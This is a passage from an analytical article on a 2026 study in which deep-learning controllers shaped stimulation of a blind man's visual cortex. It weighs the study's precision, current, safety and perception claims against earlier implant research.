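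Nobody would know the correct values of the 13 settings for a new patient. In the team's method, the patient compares two images produced with different settings and picks the one that looks better. An algorithm uses the answers to choose the next pair and gradually narrow down the settings. The researchers tried this on 100 simulated patients. After about 75 comparisons, the results were close to those with the correct settings, and the final recognition rate was 92%. Guessing the settings gave rates between 58.6% and 78.3%. Personalising the settings improved the images for 99 of the 100.

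These patients were simulated, and they "saw" whatever the simulator computed. The researchers made the test harder by giving the network thresholds that were off by up to 300% and by adding noise to the patients' answers. The method still beat the alternatives in most of these conditions. But the researchers had also assumed that patients would tend to prefer the image with the smaller computed error.

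*Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 17 sighted students. The students looked at simulated phosphenes on a monitor and made 60 comparisons in each of three versions of the experiment. In the standard version, 16 of the 17 ended up favouring the personalised images over the alternatives. All 17 did when the network had wrong thresholds, and 14 did when the simulated user's settings lay outside the range the network had trained on.

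The sighted participants' individual choices, however, matched those of the simulated patient only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Many of the pairs may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, but the simulated patients still predicted people's choices poorly. The final error was 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the earlier simulations. The test was also very different from testing blind people with electrodes in the retina, because the participants were sighted and viewed a simulator's output on a monitor.

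Van der Grinten and colleagues provided a similar simulator for the cortex in 2024. By default, it treats phosphenes as round spots that don't affect one another, although users can program interactions. The woman in the 2021 study often saw two electrodes' phosphenes merge into one, so a network trained on the default version would have learned from a simplified model of phosphenes.

The 2026 team replaced the simulator with a forward model learned from one man's recordings, so the controller no longer depended on assumptions about what phosphenes look like or on the man's ability to choose between pairs of images. However, its targets were neural activity rather than the images that the retinal networks had used as targets, so they were not directly linked to perception.

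*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used models of higher visual areas, which respond to whole objects, to choose where to stimulate the brains of two macaques during a recognition task. The stimulation changed the animals' choices, and the effects across sites correlated strongly with the models' predictions.

The 2026 approach also takes longer to set up for each person. The 2023 retinal network could work for any patient whose 13 settings fell within its range, and its designers estimated that the comparisons would take minutes. The cortical forward model took 26 days of recordings to build and describes only the array in this man's brain.

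## Was the AI more precise, and did it need less current?

Both AI controllers came closer to the target responses than the conventional methods did, and they needed less current. The published abstract of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, the universities' statements and DeepTech all report this, but none specifies the size of either advantage, the conventional methods, the error measure or the number of test trials.

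An error 5% smaller and an error half as large would both count as outperforming. The word "significantly" in the preprint's abstract doesn't tell us how much smaller the error was, because in research papers it usually means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With enough trials, even a tiny difference can be significant in this sense.

### What "precise" means here

Precision in this comparison means how closely the activity recorded across the array matched a pattern the researchers had chosen in advance. It doesn't mean the man saw a sharper picture. Beyeler says in UC Santa Barbara's statement that "what we put into the brain is not necessarily what the person perceives".

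For example, when Fernández and colleagues stimulated several electrodes at once in the 2021 study, activity fell at all of the targeted electrodes in 16% of trials, yet the woman still reported a weak percept. Matching activity on 96 channels also leaves most of the cortex unmeasured. Van der Grinten and colleagues cite an estimate that current through a single electrode activates tens to thousands of neurons, so two responses that look the same in the array's recordings could involve different cells. Even perfect control of this region might not produce a recognisable object, since neurons in the early visual areas mainly respond to small local features, according to *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*.

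Without knowing how error was measured, it is hard to know what kind of match the AI achieved. Suppose the target on three channels is 10, 20 and 30. One method produces 5, 10 and 15, and another produces 14, 16 and 30. The first has the right shape at half the strength, so its correlation with the target is a perfect 1, compared with 0.92 for the second. But the second has a much smaller total squared error, 32 against 350. A measure that ignores overall strength would not count overly weak stimulation as an error, which would be a problem in a test that also compares currents.

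### Why some targets are out of reach

The researchers also found that the responses they could achieve lie on the "intrinsic low-dimensional manifold" of cortical activity. One can think of each response on 96 channels as a point in a space with 96 dimensions. The responses fill only a small part of this space because nearby neurons tend to vary together, so a few shared patterns can describe most of any response:

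r ≈ m + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here m is the average response, each v is a fixed pattern across the 96 channels, each a is the strength of that pattern in this response, and k is much smaller than 96. In this formula the responses lie on a flat surface, but a "manifold" can also be curved. "Intrinsic" means that the surface comes from the cortex's own activity rather than from the stimulation. The abstract doesn't give the number of dimensions or the share of the activity they capture.

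Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two channels and the activity on channel B is always 0.8 times that on channel A. Stimulation could then reach a target of A = 10 and B = 8, but the closest it could get to a target of A = 10 and B = 2 is about A = 7.1 and B = 5.7. A better network or a longer search would not help, because no stimulation pattern changes the ratio between the channels.

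A prosthesis could still produce many different responses. If the cortex had ten shared patterns and a controller could set each one to five distinguishable strengths, there would be almost ten million possible responses. But a blind person might not be able to tell them apart, and they might not include the ones needed to show a chair or a doorway.

Low-dimensional activity is common in the visual system. A poster by Aleksejs Timčenko in The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026) describes recordings from nerve fibres that run from the retina to the midbrain in mice. While the mice watched ten-second clips of natural scenes, the fibres' joint activity was concentrated in a small number of patterns, which explained a significant fraction of the response. This supports the general idea but provides little evidence about this man's cortex, because the recordings were of natural vision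 in mice and from a different part of the brain.

The stronger claim that no stimulation could ever leave the manifold calls for caution, because the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, probably with one standard kind of pulse train. Other timings might produce other responses. Part of the similarity between channels may also come from the measurement, since electrodes 0.4 mm apart can pick up some of the same signals. The manifold may also change over time. Zhou and colleagues describe recordings from the woman's implant in which the synchrony between electrodes gradually declined over the months, which could change how many independent patterns the array records.

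### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison's one real strength is that the researchers tested the patterns in the man's cortex as well as in the forward model. Researchers in the macaque experiment described earlier also tested a model's predictions in living brains, but they judged success by the animals' choices, not by recorded activity.

How much the result means depends partly on how the researchers chose the target responses, which the public accounts don't explain. They could have used a response that the array had already recorded. That target would be reachable, because the cortex had produced it before, and the researchers could resend the original stimulation pattern to see how closely the new response matched the recorded one. The match would still be imperfect, because the same current can have different effects at different times, so a controller with about the same error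 would be close to the practical limit.

Recorded targets would make it easier to save current, though, because the original patterns were mostly random and not designed to use little current. A search could well find a pattern that produces the same response with less. Invented targets, such as strong activity in the shape of a letter, would be closer to what a prosthesis needs, but many of them might lie off the manifold and so be impossible to produce.

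The rival methods also need a fair chance. In the two-electrode example from the previous section, an operator who considered each electrode alone sent currents of 26 and 34 and overshot both targets, with a squared error of 18.3. Now let the operator make one correction, multiplying both currents by the same factor. The best factor is about 0.84:

| Method | Total current | Response (A, B) | Squared error |
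|---|---|---|---|
| Each electrode alone | 60 | 16.4, 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Each electrode alone, rescaled | 50.2 | 13.7, 16.4 | 0.9 |
| Both solved together | 50 | 13, 17 | 0 |

In this example, adjusting one number removes 95% of the error and nearly all of the difference in current. The cortex is much less orderly, so a single factor would probably help much less there. Still, an AI method trained on 6,302 recorded stimulations should be compared with other methods that have had some tuning on the same recordings.

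Comparing the AI with two fairly simple methods would be especially informative. One searches the recorded responses for the closest match to the target and resends the stimulation pattern that produced it. The other uses a linear model, which assumes that the effects of the electrodes add up. If the AI beat only a fixed one-electrode-one-pixel rule, the gain might come from calibrating the stimulation to this man, and a simpler program might achieve much of it. Beating a well-tuned linear model as well would be much better evidence that the cortex's nonlinear behaviour makes deep learning worthwhile. The public accounts don't make clear which of these comparisons the team tried.

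The methods should also have the same limits on current. If the AI could use 30 electrodes and another method only five, or if one method had a higher maximum current per electrode, the results would partly reflect those limits. The fairest presentation would plot error against current for each method, showing whether the AI was more accurate at every level of current or had found a different balance between accuracy and current.

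### Could the timing have favoured one method?

The cortex and the electrodes change over time, so a method might do better because the researchers tested it on a better day. Fernández says in Neuroscience News that stimulated neurons "can become more sensitive or fatigued". The risk is greater here because the AI had to learn from recordings before it could be tested, so its trials would tend to fall later in the six months. If the trials of the conventional methods came from earlier sessions, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in results was due to the method or the date.

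This could favor either side. *The Long-Term Stability of Intracortical Microstimulation and the Foreign Body Response* followed rats with electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The current they needed to detect stimulation, called the threshold, fell during the first seven weeks, then held steady or rose, depending on the layer of cortex. In the woman in the 2021 study, thresholds rose over the last four months. If the man's cortex behaved like hers, late testing would have made low currents harder to achieve, and the AI's true advantage would be larger than the measured one. In the early weeks of an implant, the measured advantage could instead be too large.

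Fatigue within a session may be less of a worry. The woman's ratings of her phosphenes' brightness and size didn't change significantly over 30 successive stimulations. But in some of her recordings, stimulation suppressed the neurons around an electrode for a few seconds, so one trial could still influence the next.

The usual remedy is to mix the methods in random order within each session, so that drift and fatigue affect them equally. The team may well have done this, since the Elche group randomised currents in earlier experiments, but neither the abstracts nor the universities' statements describe the order.

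### Which current was lower?

"Less current" could mean less in total, less through each active electrode, or a lower peak on the electrode that carries the most. One of these can fall while another rises, as in the 2021 thresholds, where splitting the stimulation among four electrodes reduced the current through each one but raised the total.

Researchers sometimes spread stimulation over several electrodes on purpose. Kim, Callier and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes*, tested whether this could strengthen a sensation of touch without concentrating too much current in one place. *Reducing Behavioral Detection Thresholds per Electrode via Synchronous, Spatially-Dependent Intracortical Microstimulation* applies the same idea in rats, because the charges needed to produce a sensation can damage very small electrodes.

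Wear on an electrode depends mostly on the current through that electrode, while battery drain and the amount of tissue excited depend more on the total across all electrodes. UC Santa Barbara says that the AI-designed patterns "required less electrical current", but not whether this means the current per electrode or the total.

### What current does to tissue and electrodes

Most safety limits concern charge, which is current multiplied by time. Each of the woman's pulses had two opposite phases of 170 microseconds each. At her mean threshold of 66.8 μA, each phase carried about 11 nanocoulombs (nC, billionths of a coulomb). Halving the current would halve the charge if the pulses stayed the same length, but weaker, longer pulses might not reduce the charge.

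The same charge is more concentrated on a smaller electrode, so researchers also calculate the charge density, the charge per phase divided by the electrode's surface area. *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* explains the best-known rule that combines the two, the Shannon equation:

log D = k − log Q

D is the charge density, Q is the charge per phase, and k is a constant that sets how cautious the limit is, most often between 1.5 and 1.8. This is the same as requiring that Q times D stay below 10ᵏ. (The review prints the units as nanocoulombs, but these values of k only make sense with microcoulombs.) The woman's thresholds pass easily:

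| | Mean threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per phase | 11.2 nC | 20.4 nC |
| Charge density | 374 μC/cm² | 680 μC/cm² |
| Q × D, in microcoulomb units | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| Shannon limit with k = 1.5 | 32 | 32 |

The Shannon equation is a poor guide for electrodes this small because it applies only to large ones, according to *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*. The paper cites a suggested limit of 4 nC per phase for electrodes with a surface below 2,000 square micrometres, and reports that restoring sensation or movement tends to take 3 to 10 nC. The woman's mean charge per phase was nearly three times the 4 nC limit. That limit may not strictly apply to her electrodes, which had a surface of roughly 3,000 square micrometres, going by the reported charge and charge density. Their rough iridium oxide coating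 also gives them a larger effective surface than their outline suggests. Still, the margin of safety is much less certain than the Shannon equation implies.

*A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* adds that the equation leaves out pulse length and the electrode's shape and material. *NeurostimML* says that safety assessments in general rest on a limited set of studies, and that nobody can precisely define when damage will occur.

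Current can harm tissue by overexciting neurons. In the experiments behind the 4 nC discussion, most cells' responses grew in proportion to the current between 10 and 100 μA, but above 80 μA a few cells stayed active after stimulation stopped. The paper describes this as a possible sign of overstimulation that could poison the cells. If a controller can reach a target with 60 μA where an older method needs 90, it might avoid this, although the 80 μA threshold was measured in animals with a different electrode.

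Stimulation can also damage the electrodes. If the voltage at an electrode's surface climbs too high, it starts chemical reactions that the second half of the pulse can't reverse, usually beginning with the splitting of water. *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* explains that the current at which this happens depends mainly on the electrode's material and falls as pulses get longer. The tips of a Utah array are so small that even tens of microamperes are highly concentrated there, according to *Improved electrode stimulation stability of Utah arrays*.

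Large currents through many electrodes at once may also provoke seizures. Fernández and colleagues raised this concern mainly about surface implants, which need milliamperes. A prosthesis with hundreds of penetrating electrodes could reach a similar total, since 100 electrodes at 50 microamperes each add up to 5 milliamperes, though spread over many small sites. The risk may be a particular concern for people with a brain injury, like the 27-year-old. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that two people with earlier traumatic brain injuries had seizures four days after receiving implants in BrainGate, a trial of devices for people with paralysis. Both had missed some or all of their preventive antiseizure medication, and neither had another seizure. Because the seizures came so soon after surgery, a lower stimulation current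 would not necessarily have prevented them.

A weaker current also excites a smaller patch of cortex, so it is less likely to affect the neurons that a neighbouring electrode is meant to control. It should leave less interference in the recording, which helps a device that has to measure the cortex between pulses. It saves power too, though the recording amplifiers and the processor use the battery regardless.

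### Why this doesn't establish long-term safety

A reduction in current in one test is weak evidence about years of use, partly because long-term use would involve much more stimulation. If each of the 6,302 stimulations that DeepTech counts used the standard train of 50 pulses, the team delivered about 315,000 pulses over 26 days. An implant running continuously at the same rate of 300 pulses a second would exceed that in 18 minutes. Even if the AI halved the current, a device used all day would put far more charge through the tissue than this experiment did.

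The best long-term data come from a different part of the brain. Xing and colleagues describe five people whose cortex was stimulated to produce sensations of touch, over 2 to 10 years and with more than 170 million pulses in total. They recorded 53 sensations that continued after the stimulation stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful or needed treatment. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 μA a year. These results are encouraging, but the sessions were intermittent and closely supervised, and Xing and colleagues warn that the results don't define a safe exposure for continuous use or for other areas of cortex.

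*Phosphene perceptions and safety of chronic visual cortex stimulation* (2020) followed one blind person for 19 months, but the electrodes were on the surface of the visual cortex, and there were only 41 test sessions. The 27-year-old's array was in place for six months.

An implant can also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to current. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* lists movement of the electrodes, scar tissue around them and decay of their materials among the causes of fading signals. If any of these problems made the recordings less accurate, a controller that relies on them might choose the wrong currents, so a future device would need limits that the software can't override. Marta Gea Ponce's poster in the programme of The Brain and the Chip is about such limits, a "hardware-enforced safety envelope" for stimulation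 driven by machine learning.

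## What did he perceive, and could it be predicted?

According to DeepTech, the 27-year-old's phosphenes were only dots, patches of light or simple shapes. In a general description of phosphenes, UC Santa Barbara says people sometimes compare them to flashes, stars or fireworks, but the university doesn't quote him.

None of the public accounts mentions him recognising an object, reading or finding his way around, and DeepTech says object recognition and reading were still far off. This doesn't mean he failed such tests, because the experiment aimed at patterns of neural activity, not pictures. The CORTIVIS trial, which he was probably part of, includes tests with letters and everyday objects, so he may have taken those in other sessions. His simple percepts are typical of the field. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* concludes that the evidence so far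 mainly supports simple shapes, letters and locating objects.

The woman in the 2021 study described such phosphenes in more detail. Fernández and colleagues asked her to rate their brightness and size from 0 to 5. Those from a single electrode were usually tiny, like "pin points" of light at arm's length, with an average size rating of 0.8. Most were white, though weak currents sometimes produced yellowish or sepia ones. Below 5 μA she often noticed only a dim "change of intensity" that she struggled to locate.

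Raising the current made her phosphenes brighter, up to about 90 μA, but didn't significantly change their size. Adding electrodes made them both brighter and larger. The stimulation settings alone therefore predict much of what a person will see, and a prediction from recorded activity has to improve on that.

### What "more consistent" could mean

According to the published abstract of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, both AI methods "elicit more consistent perception". Neither the abstract nor the universities' statements report how the researchers measured consistency, how often they repeated each test or how large the improvement was.

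One simple measure is how often two repetitions get the same answer. If the man sees a phosphene with probability p each time, two repetitions agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At threshold, where p is 0.5, they agree half the time. If p rises to 0.9, they agree 82% of the time.

Ratings of brightness or size need a different measure, such as their standard deviation over repeated trials. Researchers can measure the scatter in position. The woman's phosphenes from the same electrode moved between sessions by less than half a degree (about the apparent width of the full Moon). Shape is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide whether two descriptions or drawings match, preferably without knowing which method produced them.

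Agreement alone can be misleading because it would be perfect even if he never saw anything, so researchers also need to report how often he saw a phosphene. Agreement also rises with the current, because a strong stimulus is far above threshold every time. The AI-designed patterns needed less current, so stronger stimulation is less likely to explain the agreement here, though the total current may not have fallen.

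To be useful, consistent phosphenes also have to differ from one target to the next. If every target produced the same white blob, the man's reports could be perfectly consistent, but he would learn nothing about the scene. Suppose one method produces average brightness ratings of 2 and 4 for two targets, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another produces 3.0 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second method's ratings vary less, but they barely distinguish the two targets.

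To repeat a stimulus, a conventional method sends the same currents again, whereas the AI can adjust the currents to the baseline to produce the same evoked response. On the woman's electrode 28, 78 μA failed six times before it worked four times, and such a controller might have raised the current for the early trials. Better control of neural activity could in this way make perception steadier, though only the inverse network was fast enough to follow quick changes in the cortex.

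Practice could produce the same improvement. The woman told horizontal from vertical lines correctly 81.4% of the time over 22 sessions, but reached 100% in the later ones. When telling a large letter O from a small one, she reached 90–95% after 70 trials and eventually made no mistakes. If the 27-year-old improved in the same way, and the AI-designed patterns came late in his six months, practice would make those patterns look more consistent than they were.

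The number of repetitions matters too. Suppose he saw a phosphene on nine of ten trials with one method and seven of ten with the other. If the 16 hits had fallen at random among the 20 trials, at least nine would have fallen in the first method's trials 29% of the time. With 100 trials per method and the same percentages, chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

### Comparing two predictors

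The activity recorded after stimulation predicted the man's reports of what he perceived better than the stimulation settings did. The published abstract says "substantially better", and UCSB Computer Science lists shape, size, brightness and colour among the qualities that the recorded activity predicted better. Neither source gives an accuracy figure for either predictor.

To make such a comparison, researchers train two programs on the same trials. One uses the settings, meaning which electrodes were on and how much current each carried, and the other uses the evoked response. Both then predict the man's answers on trials left out of the training. Researchers can score yes-or-no predictions by the percentage correct, and brightness predictions by their average distance from the actual ratings.

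The choice of held-out trials can affect the result. If researchers pick them at random, other trials from the same day remain in the training data. Recordings drift from day to day, so a program could identify a trial's day from its recording. If the man saw more phosphenes on some days than on others, identifying the day would by itself improve the program's predictions. Holding out whole days is a harder test and closer to how someone would use a prosthesis. The public accounts don't make clear which test the team used.

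Both programs should also be equally flexible. A linear model of the settings can't represent interactions between electrodes, while the evoked response already contains their effects. Predictions from the recording might be better for that reason alone, so a fair comparison would also use a neural network for the settings.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. If the man's phosphenes were nearly always white, as the woman's usually were, a program that always answered "white" would score very well on colour without using any information about the trial.

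### Why a recording can tell us more than the settings

The same current can produce a percept on one trial and not on the next. Because the stimulation settings are identical on both trials, they can't explain the difference, but a recording of brain activity can if it reflects what changed in the cortex.

In an invented example, every trial uses the threshold current, so the man sees a phosphene half the time. The cortex is excitable on half of the trials, and he sees a phosphene on 90% of those and 10% of the others. The settings are identical on every trial, so a program that receives only the settings can correctly predict whether he sees a phosphene at most 50% of the time. A program whose recording always shows the state of the cortex is right 90% of the time. If the recording shows the correct state only 80% of the time, the program is still right 74% of the time.

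The advantage shrinks if the test includes many easy trials. Suppose that two thirds of the currents are so far above or below threshold that either program always gets them right:

| Trials in the test | Settings only | Recording always shows the state | Recording shows it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at threshold | 50% | 90% | 74% |
| One third at threshold | 83% | 97% | 91% |

Even an exact accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of currents, because the same two programs can be 40 percentage points apart in one test and less than 14 in another.

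Information theory offers a more general argument. Let s be the settings, r the evoked response and p the percept. If the current affected perception only through the activity in r, then

I(s; p) ≤ I(r; p)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Under that condition, the settings could never be more informative than the response. But the array records only a small sample of the neurons that the current affects, and the recording contains noise. The settings could easily have been the better predictor in practice, so the result is not trivial. It suggests that the sample captured a good part of what varied in the man's perception.

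A prosthesis could not use the evoked response to choose a stimulation pattern, because the response exists only after the pulses. To plan a percept, it would have to use the response that the forward model predicts. That prediction, f(s, b), contains no information beyond the settings and the baseline, so it could improve on the settings alone only by using the information in the baseline or by better accounting for how the electrodes interact. If much of the variation in perception arises after the baseline recording ends, the measured response will predict the man's reports better than any forecast made before the pulses.

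Even if a recording comes too late to change the stimulus, a device could use it to check whether a phosphene probably appeared, or to find thresholds without asking the user each time. The Elche group had already been working on this.

### The 2025 study of two volunteers

In November 2025 the group published *Neural correlates of phosphene perception in blind individuals* in *Science Advances*, with Grani as first author. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, the team implanted a 100-electrode array in the visual cortex of each of two blind volunteers and recorded the activity around the electrodes during stimulation experiments. They found they could accurately predict "subjective visual experience" from these recordings.

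Several experts commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh explained which findings came from both volunteers and which from only one:

| What the volunteers reported | Volunteers | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a phosphene appeared | Both | More activity when they saw one |
| How bright it was | One | Activity related to brightness |
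| One phosphene or two in succession | Both | Activity related to the number seen |

Faster or longer trains of pulses made the phosphenes brighter. Both volunteers saw two separate phosphenes when the gap between two successive trains was around 300 milliseconds, close to the quarter of a second that the woman had needed in the earlier study.

The abstract and the comments give no accuracy figures for the predictions. Chen describes the relationships as statistically significant, but significance doesn't measure how strong they were.

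The brightness result also does not show how much the recording adds. Longer trains presumably excite more activity and produce brighter phosphenes, so activity and brightness could rise together even if the recording added no information beyond the length of the train. A stricter test would keep the settings fixed and check whether activity still followed brightness. The 2026 study goes further because it compares recordings with settings directly. It also uses the pattern of activity across the whole array, while the experts mostly describe the earlier findings in terms of the amount of activity.

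Antonio Lozano, a member of Fernández's group, describes an analysis of neural responses recorded after stimulation, which the team used to work out what the volunteers had probably just seen. Fernández's description sounds more like a forecast made before stimulation. He says in Miguel Hernández University's statement, which Neuroscience News republished, that the group "can now predict whether a specific electrical stimulation will produce a visual perception".

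The university's statement also says the volunteers recognised complex patterns, movements, shapes and even some letters. But John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital noted that the study examined individual phosphenes, not shapes or scenes. The volunteers may well have seen the letters in other sessions. Predicting the brightness of one phosphene is much easier than predicting whether someone will see a letter.

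### Was he one of the two?

The abstract, the university's statement and the experts' comments don't identify the two volunteers. Lozano calls them "two new participants", which rules out the woman from the 2021 study. The obvious candidates are the 65-year-old, who received his array around the end of 2022, and the 27-year-old, who received his in 2024. Both dates fit a paper published in 2025, and Pezaris's statement that the implants were in place for six months fits both men.

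There may be other candidates. The programme of The Brain and the Chip lists a poster on recordings from a Utah array in an "early-blind participant". That description fits neither the woman nor the 65-year-old, and it would fit the 27-year-old only if he didn't meet the CORTIVIS requirement of at least 12 years of useful vision.

The answer matters because the two studies seem to support each other. If the 27-year-old took part in both, part of that agreement comes from the same man and the same array. The 65-year-old regained some natural sight soon after his operation, so the researchers would have had to make sure that he didn't mistake light in the room for a phosphene.

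### How outside experts reacted

Pezaris, who declared no conflict of interest, was the most enthusiastic about the 2025 study. He wrote that the team appeared to have solved two major problems: finding the current each electrode needs, and doing so automatically for many electrodes. He also listed reasons for caution, including the small sample, differences between the two patients and the unknown lifetime of the electrodes. "Solved" seems too strong, because the method had worked in two people for six months.

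Lozano was more cautious on this point, even though he belongs to Fernández's group (he was working elsewhere during the experiments). He called the results clear and robust but said that other researchers needed to replicate them in more people.

Chen said faster calibration would let patients start using a device sooner and could find the lowest current that still produces useful vision, which would reduce the risk of seizures. She added that researchers have had some control over where phosphenes appear but much less over how bright they are. If a device could set brightness reliably, it could show differences in light as well as outlines. Chen co-founded Phosphoenix, a neurotechnology company, and has published with Fernández.

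Chris Klink of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, whose laboratory collaborates with Fernández's, raised the problem of what automatic calibration would be like for the user, which the paper had barely discussed. The user wouldn't have to answer questions but would still see the flashes. Testing each of 1,000 electrodes ten times, with half the stimulations above threshold, would produce 5,000 meaningless phosphenes. Klink noted that the volunteers had been highly motivated and that a patient at home might find this harder to accept.

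Klink also said that volunteers are valuable because, unlike animals, they can describe what they see. Experimenters can, however, test far more combinations of settings in animals.

### Does the recorded activity cause the percept?

Something can be a good predictor without being a cause, as a barometer is for storms. In the 2026 abstract, the researchers write that they "causally shape" activity in the visual cortex. This is justified, because they chose the currents and the activity followed, but it doesn't establish that this particular activity made the man see what he reported.

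The percept could come from cells that the array can't record. The current excites those cells too, and the recorded activity could rise and fall with theirs without causing the percept. The 2021 recordings give some reason to take this seriously, because the woman's reports didn't always match the rise or fall in her recorded activity.

When the man was paying close attention on a trial, his cortex might have responded more strongly, and he might also have been more willing to say that he saw something. The recording would then predict his answer partly because it reflected his attention.

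Seeing a phosphene could also affect the recorded brain activity. *Cortical Dynamics of Phosphene Perception* compared brain waves from trials when the woman did and didn't see a phosphene, using 16 electrodes on the scalp. Measures of the connections between brain areas began to differ about 200 milliseconds after stimulation started. Slow rhythms near the front of the head differed from about 600 milliseconds. The researchers link this later difference to attention, evaluation and decisions, not to the first response of the visual cortex.

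If the 27-year-old received the standard 166-millisecond train of pulses, only about 34 milliseconds of pulse-free recording remained before the 200-millisecond mark. In a longer recording, some of the activity in the visual cortex could result from his noticing the phosphene. Such activity could help predict his report, but a controller that reproduced it wouldn't necessarily reproduce the percept.

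The evidence from the woman is weak, however. Her 90 trials used currents from 0 to 160 μA, and the trials in which she saw something presumably had higher currents on average. Some of the differences between seen and unseen trials may therefore come from the current itself. The measure of connections also used a moving window of 166 milliseconds, which blurs its timing.

The AI controllers could help distinguish between these explanations. Because the cortex's responses lie on a low-dimensional manifold, many different current patterns should produce nearly the same evoked response. The researchers could stimulate with several of these patterns and ask the man to describe each phosphene. If his descriptions stayed the same, that would be good evidence that perception depends on the response, or on something closely tied to it. The researchers could also keep the currents fixed and check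 whether his descriptions changed with the response.

His reports of what he perceived apparently became more consistent when the controllers brought activity closer to its target, which is some evidence for this. But the AI-designed patterns also used different currents from the conventional ones, and he may have received them at different times, so the finding isn't conclusive.

### How reliable were his reports?

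Only the man could see his phosphenes, which limits every claim about his perception. Researchers can still test whether a person's reports depend on the stimulation.

The most basic is the blank trial, in which the participant expects a stimulus but no current flows. Without blanks, someone who said "yes" every time would seem to have perfect and perfectly consistent perception. With them, researchers can compare hits with false alarms, which are reports of a phosphene on a blank. A standard way to combine the two is

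d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the reports don't distinguish real stimulation from blanks at all. The woman's 947 hits in 1,000 real trials and 23 false alarms in 500 blanks give a d′ of about 3.3, which is excellent.

The formula also shows why hits alone aren't enough to measure perception. If the woman had only become more willing to say "yes", her hits might have risen from 94.7% to 97.5% and her false alarms from 4.6% to 9%, but her d′ would still have been 3.3. Without the blanks to measure false alarms, the extra hits would have looked like better perception.

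A forced choice avoids much of this problem, because being readier to say "yes" doesn't help. The researchers gave the woman two intervals, only one of which contained a stimulus that should produce a phosphene, and asked her which it was. She was right more than 95% of the time. As with the blanks, the public accounts don't make clear whether the 27-year-old had tests of this kind.

Spontaneous phosphenes are another source of false reports. In the first days after her operation, the woman saw one every five to ten seconds. If they came at random, the chance of at least one in any given second was 10–18%. Six weeks later, they came every 30 to 60 seconds, which lowered the chance to 2–3%. After 12 weeks they were only occasional. If the 27-year-old's spontaneous phosphenes followed a similar pattern, his early reports would have been the least reliable.

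The woman also had help from a tone that announced each stimulation, and she learned that the phosphenes from stimulation always appeared in the same general region. A tone makes it easier to ignore spontaneous flashes, but it also makes a person expect a phosphene. Before her operation, she had spontaneous flashes more often when she heard loud sounds or was startled. The tone also sounded on her blank trials, so any phosphene it provoked on those trials would have counted as a false alarm.

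In a comparison of methods, the participant shouldn't know which one will be used next. The optimizer took much longer than the inverse network to calculate a pattern, so if the team calculated patterns during the session, the man could have guessed from a long pause that the next one came from the optimizer. He might then have expected a clearer phosphene. Preparing the patterns in advance or making all the pauses equally long would avoid this.

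Researchers can sometimes check a report against the outside world. When the 65-year-old first said that he could see movement, two days after his operation, the team suspected spontaneous phosphenes and tried to reassure him, but he insisted. Alfaro and colleagues write that one of the researchers then moved their arms into different positions, and the man described the position correctly every time. Researchers can't check a phosphene this directly, because there is no object in the room to compare it with.

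Eye movements make it harder to establish where a phosphene appears. The woman's phosphenes moved with her eyes, so before each stimulation she placed a finger on the raised point of the drawing tablet and tried to look straight ahead. *Eye movements and the perceived location of phosphenes* (2021) examined this effect in blind people with stimulators in the visual cortex. According to Review of Optometry's *See with the brain*, a report on that research, eye movements still changed where people perceived phosphenes even after years without sight. The same electrode can therefore seem to produce a phosphene in a different place the next time, even when the person reports each position honestly and precisely.

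UC Santa Barbara lists shape, size, brightness and colour as features of what the 27-year-old perceived. Eye movements should affect these less than they affect position, which makes eye movements less of a problem for the published predictions. But position matters most for a prosthesis that builds pictures out of dots, and the university doesn't say whether the recordings predicted position.

One possible solution is to rely less on users' reports. *Large scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* points out that many blind users can't hold their gaze steady and that spontaneous phosphenes interfere with testing. It introduces NEUmap, a largely automated method that uses patterns in the visual cortex's spontaneous activity to work out where phosphenes should appear. The user doesn't have to point to each phosphene, though someone would still have to check the finished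 map against what the user sees.

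## What can a result from one patient show?

The 2026 experiment could support three increasingly broad claims: that the method worked in this man, that it can work in a human, and that it will work in most patients. "Work" here means steering the recorded activity more accurately and with less current than conventional methods do, not giving anyone useful sight.

If the method worked in this man, it can work in a human. One clear success is enough to refute the argument, which a sceptic could have made before the experiment, that a blind person's cortex responds too erratically for any model to control. Herrick (2026), in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*, fairly calls the experiment a "proof-of-concept study". Measurements on one man, however many, cannot show how many patients the method would work for.

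### The case for studying one person closely

In a small-N design (N is the number of participants), researchers take a very large number of measurements from a few people and analyse each person separately. Each person usually goes through every condition many times, so researchers can compare each person's results only with their own. Differences between people in age, health or anatomy can't distort the comparison.

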